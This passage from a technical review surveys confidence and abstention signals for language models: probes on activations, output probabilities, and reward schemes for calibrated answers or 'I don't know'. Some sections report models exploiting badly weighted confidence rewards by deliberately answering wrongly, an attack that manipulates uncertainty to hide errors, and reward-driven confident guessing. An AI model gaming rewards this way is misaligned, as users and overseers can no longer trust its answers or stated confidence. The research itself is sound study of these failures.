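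On general-knowledge questions, switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm reduced the share of streams with an error rate above the 10% target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On a set of requests that often matched none of the listed options, the switch raised the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%, because the model answered fewer cases and its remaining answers were no more reliable.

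### Rules for testing a reliability signal

A test should hold out whole environments, preferably several different ones. ConfidNet would have looked better than the MSP if tested only on the new hospital's slides, but worse if tested only on the camera traps. Environments also stop being unseen once researchers use them to improve a method. Saeed and colleagues removed distance from their score after earlier runs on the same benchmark had exposed the problem. They then ran new experiments with larger test sets, but they had already seen those kinds of shift.

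Benchmarks should set the confidence threshold before testing on shifted data. Kamath and colleagues' coverage at 80% accuracy measures how well confidence scores rank answers, because finding the threshold that gives 80% requires the correct answers to the test data. A user without those answers might set the MSP threshold on SQuAD and get much lower accuracy on questions from other sources. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, two scores had almost the same AURC, but one exceeded the target three times as often as the other, a difference that only thresholds set in advance could show.

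Tests also need cases that the model gets wrong with confidence. Saeed and colleagues created such cases by removing the correct option from the list, so that every remaining answer was wrong. With the larger model, their full system abstained on 41% of these cases, but the figure ranged from 14% to 72% between training runs. A benchmark with only ordinary and obviously strange cases would have missed this weakness. Rabanser shows that someone can also deliberately manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people a service while its accuracy stays high, and proposes checking calibration as part of the defence.

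Error rates are comparable only at equal coverage. With a 5% error target, Saeed and colleagues' full system never exceeded the target on the smaller model, but it also never answered a shifted case. In the table above, the conformal sets have higher error rates partly because they answered a larger share of cases. A fair comparison requires either the same coverage for every method in each environment or the whole risk–coverage curve. Matching methods on average coverage across environments is not enough, because one method may answer mostly easy tasks while another answers more of the hard ones.

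Finally, every comparison should include the MSP, calculated from the same classifier and with enough numerical precision to preserve its ranking. If a new score comes with a retrained classifier, the comparison should also include that classifier's MSP. Otherwise, an improvement in the classifier's accuracy can be mistaken for an improvement in the score.

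## Reading reliability from a language model's outputs and activations

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities provide a reliability signal without further training. The activations that produce them may contain more information, but reading them requires a probe trained on labelled examples from a particular environment.

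### Output probabilities before and after chat training

Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the options were lettered and the models saw them all before choosing, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, and including example questions in the prompt also improved calibration. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

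Lettered options make each answer a single token. In free text, a model can split its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions, so each wording gets a low probability even though all of them name the right person. To avoid this, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability of "true", which they call P(True), helped separate right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic and programming. P(True) worked better when they first showed the model several of its own attempts at the question.

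Most people use chat models, which developers have trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) measured the MSP of 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using nearly 600,000 prompts. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But the MSP tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it usually separated the two better in the more accurate models. The table shows six of the 14 models.

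| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. Mixtral, one of the exceptions, answered more questions correctly than Llama 2 70B, but its MSP was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

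Plaut and colleagues conclude that chat training distorts but does not erase a model's information about uncertainty. A brief test by Kadavath and colleagues supports this. Their chat-trained models were also miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several sets of questions.

A distorted score is still usable if someone sets the threshold from examples. Plaut and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducted 1 or 2 points for a wrong answer. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, a model should then answer when its probability of being right is above 1/2 or 2/3, respectively, but an overconfident model would answer too many questions at either threshold. Plaut and colleagues instead used 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold for each model's score. Abstaining below that threshold substantially raised the number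 of points under both penalties. A new kind of question may need a new threshold. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, a fixed threshold on the MSP often let through too many errors on unfamiliar tasks.

These chat models all date from 2023 and 2024, and the prompts asked them for a letter with no explanation. A model that reasons at length first may behave differently, because its reasoning has largely determined the answer before it gives the letter.

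### A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before writing anything, the probability that they would answer a question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". After the models were trained on trivia, P(IK) helped identify which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions they could answer, but it was poorly calibrated on these tasks.

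Such a predictor might have learned only which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of roughly equal ability but different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so each predictor had learned at least a little about its particular model.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a much simpler probe. They recorded a model's activations in one layer at the last token of each question, before the model had written any of its answer, and then checked whether the answer was right. Let $\mu_{\text{true}}$ be the average activation vector before right answers and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ the average before wrong ones. For a new question with activations $h$, the score is

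$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad \mu=\tfrac12(\mu_{\text{true}}+\mu_{\text{false}}).$$

The vector $w$ points from the average activation before wrong answers to the average before right ones, and the score measures how far the new question lies from the midpoint $\mu$ along this direction. Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) before right answers and (1, −1) before wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\mu$ is (2.5, 1). A new question at (4, 2) scores $(1.5\times 3+1\times 4)/5=1.7$. The score is positive, so the question falls on the side of the right answers, but the score is not a probability.

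They trained this probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a second predictor on a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model. This predictor could learn which topics or kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, but it had no access to that model's activations. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

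| Test questions | Probe | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The question text predicted performance on new trivia questions better than the probe did for five of the six models, but the probe did better for all six on birth years, cities and sums. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the model's knowledge that also applies to other kinds of fact. A probe trained on about 160 trivia questions performed reasonably well, and one trained on 2,560 did as well as one trained on the full set of more than 48,000.

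The probe was close to chance on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions. But arithmetic alone cannot explain the result, because the same probe worked well on simple sums. A bigger obstacle may be that a word problem takes several steps, none of which the model has written down when the question ends. The models also were not specially prompted to reason, and they got only 11% to 44% of the problems right.

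The probe's threshold transferred less well than its ranking. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on the questions about cities. With a threshold set on trivia, its accuracy at sorting right answers from wrong ones was 50%, compared with 77% for a probe trained on the city questions. Nearly all the scores presumably fell on the same side of the threshold.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probe was usually a better guide than the confidence that models stated in words when asked. For the largest model's answers to simple sums, however, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 and the probe 0.84. They did not compare the probe with the probabilities of the generated answers, which are harder to beat.

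### Probes under five degrees of shift

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to find out how quickly they stop working as the test data becomes less like the training data. Their framework, ProbeDrift, uses three collections of questions whose answers average about two words, and three tasks with longer outputs, such as news summaries. Most of the probes read activations from the answer as well as the question.

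For each test collection, probes were trained on five sets of 1,800 examples. The first set came from the test collection itself, and the second from a mixture of nine other collections. The third came from a single other collection with the same task, such as medical questions for a probe tested on trivia. The fourth mixed several collections with a different task, and the fifth used only one of those.

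They measured performance with the *prediction–rejection ratio*, or PRR. As a user rejects more and more of the answers with the lowest scores, the average correctness of the remaining ones should rise. Plotting this average against the share rejected gives a curve, and the PRR compares the area under it with the areas for random and perfect rejection:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

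A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, a random one has a PRR of 0, and one that is worse than random has a negative PRR. For example, if 60% of answers are right, random rejection gives an area of 0.60 and perfect rejection gives about 0.91. A score with an area of 0.75 achieves about 0.49 of the possible gain over random rejection, and this fraction is its PRR.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes are small neural networks that read the activations of the middle or last layer. The untrained baseline is the probability of the whole generated sequence.

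| Probe's training data | Short answers: middle layer | Short answers: last layer | Short answers: sequence probability | Long answers: middle layer | Long answers: sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Nine other collections | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One collection, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
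| Several collections, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One collection, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat the sequence probability only when its training examples came from the same collection as the test. In the last setting, its score had fallen by about half. A second model, Gemma-2-9B, showed the same pattern, and the probe's score fell from 0.58 to 0.21 while the sequence probability scored 0.64. Only one method that used a trained probe beat the sequence probability on short answers from a new environment. It did so for one model in the mildest shift, by 0.59 to 0.57, and it included the sequence probability as one of its components.

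Sequence probability has the same PRR, 0.57, in every row because it needs no training examples and the test answers do not change. The constant value is therefore not evidence that sequence probability works in every environment, and on long answers it was no better than chance.

A likely reason is that a long answer's probability depends heavily on its length and wording. If each word had a probability of 0.9, a two-word answer would have a probability of 0.81 and a 37-word answer about 0.02, whether or not either answer was true. Stacey and colleagues tried eight other untrained scores, including several that measure how well repeated answers agree, and none had an average PRR above 0.10 on long answers.

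Each probe result comes from a single training run. When Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the training five times, the middle-layer probe's average PRR after training on a different task was 0.22, compared with 0.30 in the original run. The published figures may therefore somewhat overstate how well the probes perform under large shifts.

### Choices that look harmless in ordinary tests

Some choices in a probe's design mattered little in the training environment but a lot elsewhere. Averaged over both models and a smaller set of tests, probes on the middle layer had a PRR of 0.58 in the training environment, and probes on the last layer 0.52. On a task other than the one they were trained on, the figures were 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging activations over all the answer's tokens did about as well in the training environment as using only the last token, but after a change of task the PRRs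 were 0.25 and 0.09. More elaborate probes were no more robust, and four times as many training examples barely helped. As with shortcuts, testing only on new examples from the training environment would give little reason to choose the better design.

How researchers judge whether an answer is correct can change the result as much as the design does. Stacey and colleagues mostly used AlignScore, which automatically measures an answer's factual consistency with a reference answer. When they had another language model, GPT-5, judge the short answers instead, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.68 to 0.45 between the first and last settings, a drop of about a third, compared with about half under AlignScore.

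The difference was larger on long answers to biomedical questions. When GPT-5 marked the answers, a probe trained on GPT-5's judgments had a PRR of 0.69 in its training environment and 0.46 after training on a different task. When AlignScore marked the same answers, the PRRs were −0.08 and 0.13, which make the probe look worthless.

Neither AlignScore nor GPT-5 is a fully reliable standard for long text. When one of the researchers compared pairs of news summaries by hand, agreement with those preferences was 0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for GPT-5, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both reached 0.80 or more on short answers. A probe can only learn correctness as its labels define it, and those labels may contain shortcuts. For example, AlignScore gave low marks to biomedical answers that were just "yes" or "no", so a probe trained on its marks could gain by learning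 to recognise short answers.

### Falling back on the untrained score

The probe was better near its training data and the sequence probability was better far from it, so Stacey and colleagues built a rule that combines the two scores according to distance. The rule ranks a new example's Mahalanobis distance among those of the training examples. It weights the two scores equally for the closest examples and gives the sequence probability more weight as distance increases. Once the new example is farther out than half of the training examples, the rule uses only the sequence probability.

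For Llama on short answers, this combination had a PRR of 0.66 in the training environment, 0.61 after training on the nine other collections, and 0.57 in the remaining settings. It never did worse than the sequence probability. Distance predicted errors poorly in Saeed and colleagues' tests, but here it was used for an easier task, which was only to indicate when the probe was outside its training environment. A false alarm also did little harm because the fallback score was good.

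The rule depends on such a fallback. On long answers, where the sequence probability was useless, the combination scored 0.20 in the training environment, while the probe alone scored 0.32. Stacey and colleagues also developed the rule on one of the three short-answer collections. The rule ranks all the test answers together, so it would need changes to score answers as they arrive.

### How information can remain while a probe fails

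Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia worked on several other kinds of fact, while Stacey and colleagues found that most transferred probes did worse than the sequence probability, a score that needs no training. The results differ partly because the shifts were different. Trivia covers many topics, and a question about a birth year is similar to a trivia question, whereas Stacey and colleagues' harder settings trained probes on a single medical collection or on summaries. The trivia probe was also compared with chance, which is easier to beat than the sequence probability, so it might have failed Stacey and colleagues' test.

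In both studies, the activations still carried information about correctness where a transferred probe failed. On GSM8K, the trivia probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 50% accuracy, but probes trained on GSM8K reached 65% to 67%. Stacey and colleagues also found that simple probes could perform well when trained and tested on the same collection. They conclude that the relation between activations and correctness differs between collections.

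Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model has two activations. The first tends to be high before right answers on trivia, and the second before right answers on word problems. The trivia probe's direction is then (1, 0) and the word-problem probe's is (0, 1), at right angles to it. Each probe works on its own kind of question, but the trivia probe gives no weight to the second activation, the only one that matters for word problems. The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from their smaller collections were also mostly at right angles, though the exceptions included those for cities and notable people.

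This is another form of the cow problem, because the probe has learned a cue that predicts correctness in one environment but not in another. A possible remedy is to retrain the probe on examples from the new environment. That may take only a few hundred labelled answers, but somebody has to notice that the environment has changed and find out which of the new answers are right.

### The same subject in a different exam

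Switching datasets changes many things at once, including topic, writing style and difficulty. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these effects within medicine. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its right answer and a wrong one. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang.

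The researchers showed each pair to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and asked whether the answer was medically correct. The probe classified the answers as right or wrong from the model's activations at the end of this prompt. The researchers supplied the answers, and mistakes that a model makes itself may be easier or harder to detect. When trained on the textbook versions, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 on new textbook questions. The table shows how much the AUROC fell with each change.

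| Change | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties not in the training data | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles | 0.10 |
| MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

The drop for specialties comes from separate probes trained on only some of the specialties. The drop for writing styles depends on which layer the probe reads. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each style, and other ways of choosing the layer gave drops between 0.08 and 0.16. A change of style may therefore cause as large a drop as the move to MMLU-medical, though a smaller one than the move to MedMCQA.

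On MedMCQA, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60, depending on the model. The question format was not the cause, because rewriting 100 of the questions in MedQA's format made almost no difference. The drop was also larger than the combined effects of style and specialty. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written caused the drop, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, the probe had partly learned what a wrong answer looks like in one exam.

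Unfamiliarity did not predict these failures well. Mishra and colleagues also tested the MedQA probe on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. These questions were further from MedQA than either exam on every surface measure, yet the probe's AUROC was 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models, though only 0.61 and 0.54 for the two smaller ones. Someone using surface distance alone to decide when to trust the probe would have trusted it more on MedMCQA, where it did worse for the larger models.

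The probe's scores were also badly calibrated, and for one model the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, needs no training. On the two larger models, it separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as the probe did, and its performance fell less when the style changed. On the smaller models, the probe separated them better, by 0.04 to 0.05.

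### When the right answer is inside the model

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but the model may not use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied this with a memory task. Each prompt contained eight nouns, each paired with an action word, then 64 random tokens, then a question about which action word belonged to one of the nouns. They drew new pairs for every prompt, so a model could not answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

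Researchers trained probes to read the right word from the activations of 16 models and examined the cases where the model gave the wrong word. For the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe found the right word in about 32% of these cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among eight words. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probe's answer usually changed to match, so the probe was not just picking the most recent word.

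A probe may confidently identify the right word while the model gives a wrong one, and the probe's raw confidence was no better at detecting errors than the model's own. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore counted the probe's confidence as positive when the probe and the model agreed and negative when they disagreed. This raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.08 over the model's own confidence. Without retraining, the advantage averaged 0.10 on unseen words, different filler text or a different amount of filler. These shifts are mild because the task stayed the same. In the original tests, the new score was not clearly better than a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible words.

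They also changed the activations during the computation, pushing them away from those typical of the model's word and towards those typical of the probe's. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average. A random push of the same size corrected far fewer errors, so the direction the probe identified does influence the output. Pushing in the probe's direction also made 3% to 36% of the previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

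### Recognising a name

A similar experiment examined a signal that affects whether a model answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* to study small Gemma and Llama models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Some of these features were active when the input named an athlete or film that the model could recall facts about, and others were active when the model could not recall facts about the one named.

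Strengthening the features for unknown names made the chat model refuse to answer questions about well-known ones. When the features for known names were strengthened instead, the model invented details about unknown names, which it would normally have declined to discuss. The features appear to work partly by disrupting a later step in which the model carries facts about a name to the point where it writes its answer.

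Recognising a name works like a learned heuristic for when to answer. It is useful when the model has also learned the fact in question, which is usually the case because text that mentions a person often also contains facts about them. It would mislead when the model has learned the name but not the fact. Ferrando and colleagues showed that artificially strengthening recognition can cause a wrong answer, but their experiments do not show what share of ordinary errors arises this way.

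Some of the mistakes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list fit this pattern. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and their trivia probe assigned that answer one of its highest scores among wrong answers. Among right answers, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, while some about lesser-known people scored low. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had the lowest scores. The probe may therefore at least partly measure how familiar the name is.

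Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the pretrained models, yet the features they found also controlled refusals in the chat versions. They infer that chat training reused an existing mechanism. If so, these models learned when to say "I don't know" partly by tying that reply to a signal of whether a name is familiar, which pretraining had formed for another purpose. The reply would then be only as reliable as name familiarity is at predicting whether the model knows the fact in question.

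## Rewarding language models for calibrated confidence and for abstaining

Developers can train a language model to state its confidence, or to reply "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong. They often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The same method has taught recent models to reason at length before answering, mostly on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. What a model learns about its own uncertainty depends on how the program scores wrong answers relative to abstentions.

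### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with Kalai's birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this grading it scores better on average than abstaining.

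Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making confident false statements because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Adding a few tests that penalise false statements would not change this incentive, so they propose changing how the main benchmarks are graded and stating the penalty for errors in the instructions.

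Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers does little to stop it guessing if it has already learned to guess. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains averages $0.9-0.1\times100=-9.1$ points per question, compared with 0 if it abstained on every question.

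Some questions can't be answered, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lacked necessary information, while others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained or pointed out the problem. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

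Two reasoning models had abstention recall 24% lower, on average, than the ordinary chat models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues also deleted necessary context from mathematics and science questions, and the reasoning models did worse on these too, although they were trained for those subjects. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models' written reasoning often expressed uncertainty but ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain on unsolvable ones.

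The two reasoning models could differ from the chat models in more than their rewards, so Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example conversations and human preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. This is more direct evidence for the guessing argument. A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall, even in the reasoning models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

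### The best response to each reward

One remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-L$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of $p-L(1-p)$, which is positive when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.83 for a penalty of 5 and about 0.91 for a penalty of 10. This is Chow's rule with the points on a different scale. Kalai and colleagues invert the formula to set the penalty. A penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, so the penalty is 3 for $t=0.75$ and 9 for $t=0.9$.

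The other main reward asks the model to state a confidence $q$ along with its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of this squared difference is called the *Brier score*. The expected reward is

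$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the model does best by reporting $q=p$, the true probability that the answer is right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The two rewards are closely related. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that rewards for stated confidence can be built from many abstention tests with different thresholds. A model that states a confidence of 0.7 is treated as if it had answered every test with a threshold below 0.7 and abstained on the others. Giving the test with threshold $t$ a weight of $2(1-t)$ produces exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues, since

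$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2.$$

The first expression is the reward for a right answer and the second the reward for a wrong one.

A badly weighted reward can encourage a model to give wrong answers deliberately. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer and loses $k$ times the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If its best answer has probability $p$ of being right and it honestly states that confidence, its expected reward is $p-kp(1-p)$. With $k=3$ and $p=0.5$, that is $-0.25$. The model could instead earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Honesty does at least as well for every $p$ only if $k$ is at most 1. Tan and colleagues give a general condition for rewards that cannot be exploited like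 this. In training experiments on question answering and mathematics, they found that models exploited some rewards that violate the condition, on selected questions, while rewards that satisfy it resisted exploitation.

Rewards with the same best response can still differ in how much expected reward a model loses by misstating its confidence. Suppose a right answer earns $q$ and a wrong one earns $q+\ln(1-q)$. If $p$ is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, either misstatement lowers it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to err in the direction that lost less reward, so the choice of reward matters whenever training falls short of the best response.

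Both derivations apply only to the training environment, because the reward depends only on what happens there. As with Chow's rule, a penalty of 10 would not stop the cow classifier from answering on random backgrounds, because its confidence stays at 0.95, above the threshold. Under the confidence reward, reporting 0.95 is optimal in the training environment, but on random backgrounds it would earn about 0.05 per picture, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

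More training in the original environment would not correct either mistake. Two models that behave identically on the training questions receive identical rewards, even if only one of them becomes cautious in a new environment. Which one results from training depends on how the model generalises, and only experiments can show that.

### Learning to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues call training with the penalty reward *Reinforced Hesitation*. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got 84% of the puzzles right. Of the answers it gave, 95% were right with a penalty of 1, 97% with a penalty of 2 and over 99% with a penalty of 10.

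The drawback was that the model answered fewer puzzles. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on about a third of them, including more than 95% of the hard ones, which made up a third of the collection. It abstained on only about 10% of the easy ones.

The trade-off was less favourable for a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, but also reduced right answers from 88.6% to about 63%. The model lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. That is still worthwhile if a wrong answer really loses 10 points, because the total score per 100 problems rises from about −25 to 35. With a penalty of 1, the model answered 87.6% of problems correctly and 6.25% incorrectly.

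With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model learned to abstain on everything. This was not the best policy available, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20, and permanent abstention scores 0. The reward favoured selective answering, but training did not find it.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen. Their reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and $c$ for a safe *fallback*, such as abstaining or undoing a change, so an attempt earns more on average than the fallback when its chance of success exceeds $c$. They tested this reward on mazes in which a small network could try to reach a goal or take an easy path to a safe square. With $c=0.4$, standard methods soon produced a network that went to the safe square every time.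 Such a network succeeds too rarely at first for attempts to earn more than the fallback, so it learns to stop trying and then has no successes to learn from. With $c=0.1$, the network hardly ever used the safe square.

Arora and colleagues replace the expected reward with

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success on a task and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The logarithm of a probability falls steeply near zero, so training keeps pushing the model to try even when it almost always falls back. The change also alters the best policy. Suppose that attempts at some task succeed with a fixed probability $p$. Maximising the new objective means always attempting the task if $p\ge c$, as before, but otherwise attempting it a fraction $(1-c)/(1-p)$ of the time instead of never. With $c=0.8$ and $p=0.5$, the model should attempt the task 40% of the time.

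They used this method to train language models on mathematics, with an instruction in each prompt setting how cautious to be. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the error rate was 8.9% with the most cautious instruction, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training, while the success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. Ordinary training gave a success rate of at most 20.9%, so the cautious model's was at most 17.8%. This means that at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right, which is below the 80% expected at $c=0.8$. The new objective may explain part of this shortfall, because it favours some attempts below the threshold.

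A single model that adjusts its caution on request would be more convenient than training a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH by putting the penalty in the prompt, but the share of abstentions varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 between separately trained models. Arora and colleagues' model responded more usefully, but they changed both the objective and the wording of the instruction, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

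### Learning to state a confidence

Damani and colleagues use the name RLCR for training with their confidence reward. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, and used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.

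The table compares RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only right answers, on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. *Calibration error* is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of right answers, after sorting answers into ten bands of confidence.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six others: AUROC | Six others: calibration error |
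|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The middle four rows all describe the answers of the ordinarily trained model. RLCR did not noticeably reduce accuracy. It scored 62.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training, and 56.2% on the other collections, compared with 53.9%. RLCR's AUROC barely fell in the new environments, while the separate model's fell from 0.66 to 0.58, but RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Its ranking of answers by confidence therefore transferred much better than the confidence values themselves, as with several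 of the probes and scores in earlier tests. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training environment is often still high.

The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. When the ordinarily trained model had to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on the other collections fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model reached 0.26 without writing any analysis.

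Training on mathematics gave weaker results. RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on five other collections, while the separate model scored 0.78 on mathematics. Showing the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on the other collections, but reduced accuracy on the latter from 50.9% to 43.8%. The strong transfer from HotpotQA may be partly due to the deliberately removed paragraphs, which gave the model practice in detecting missing evidence.

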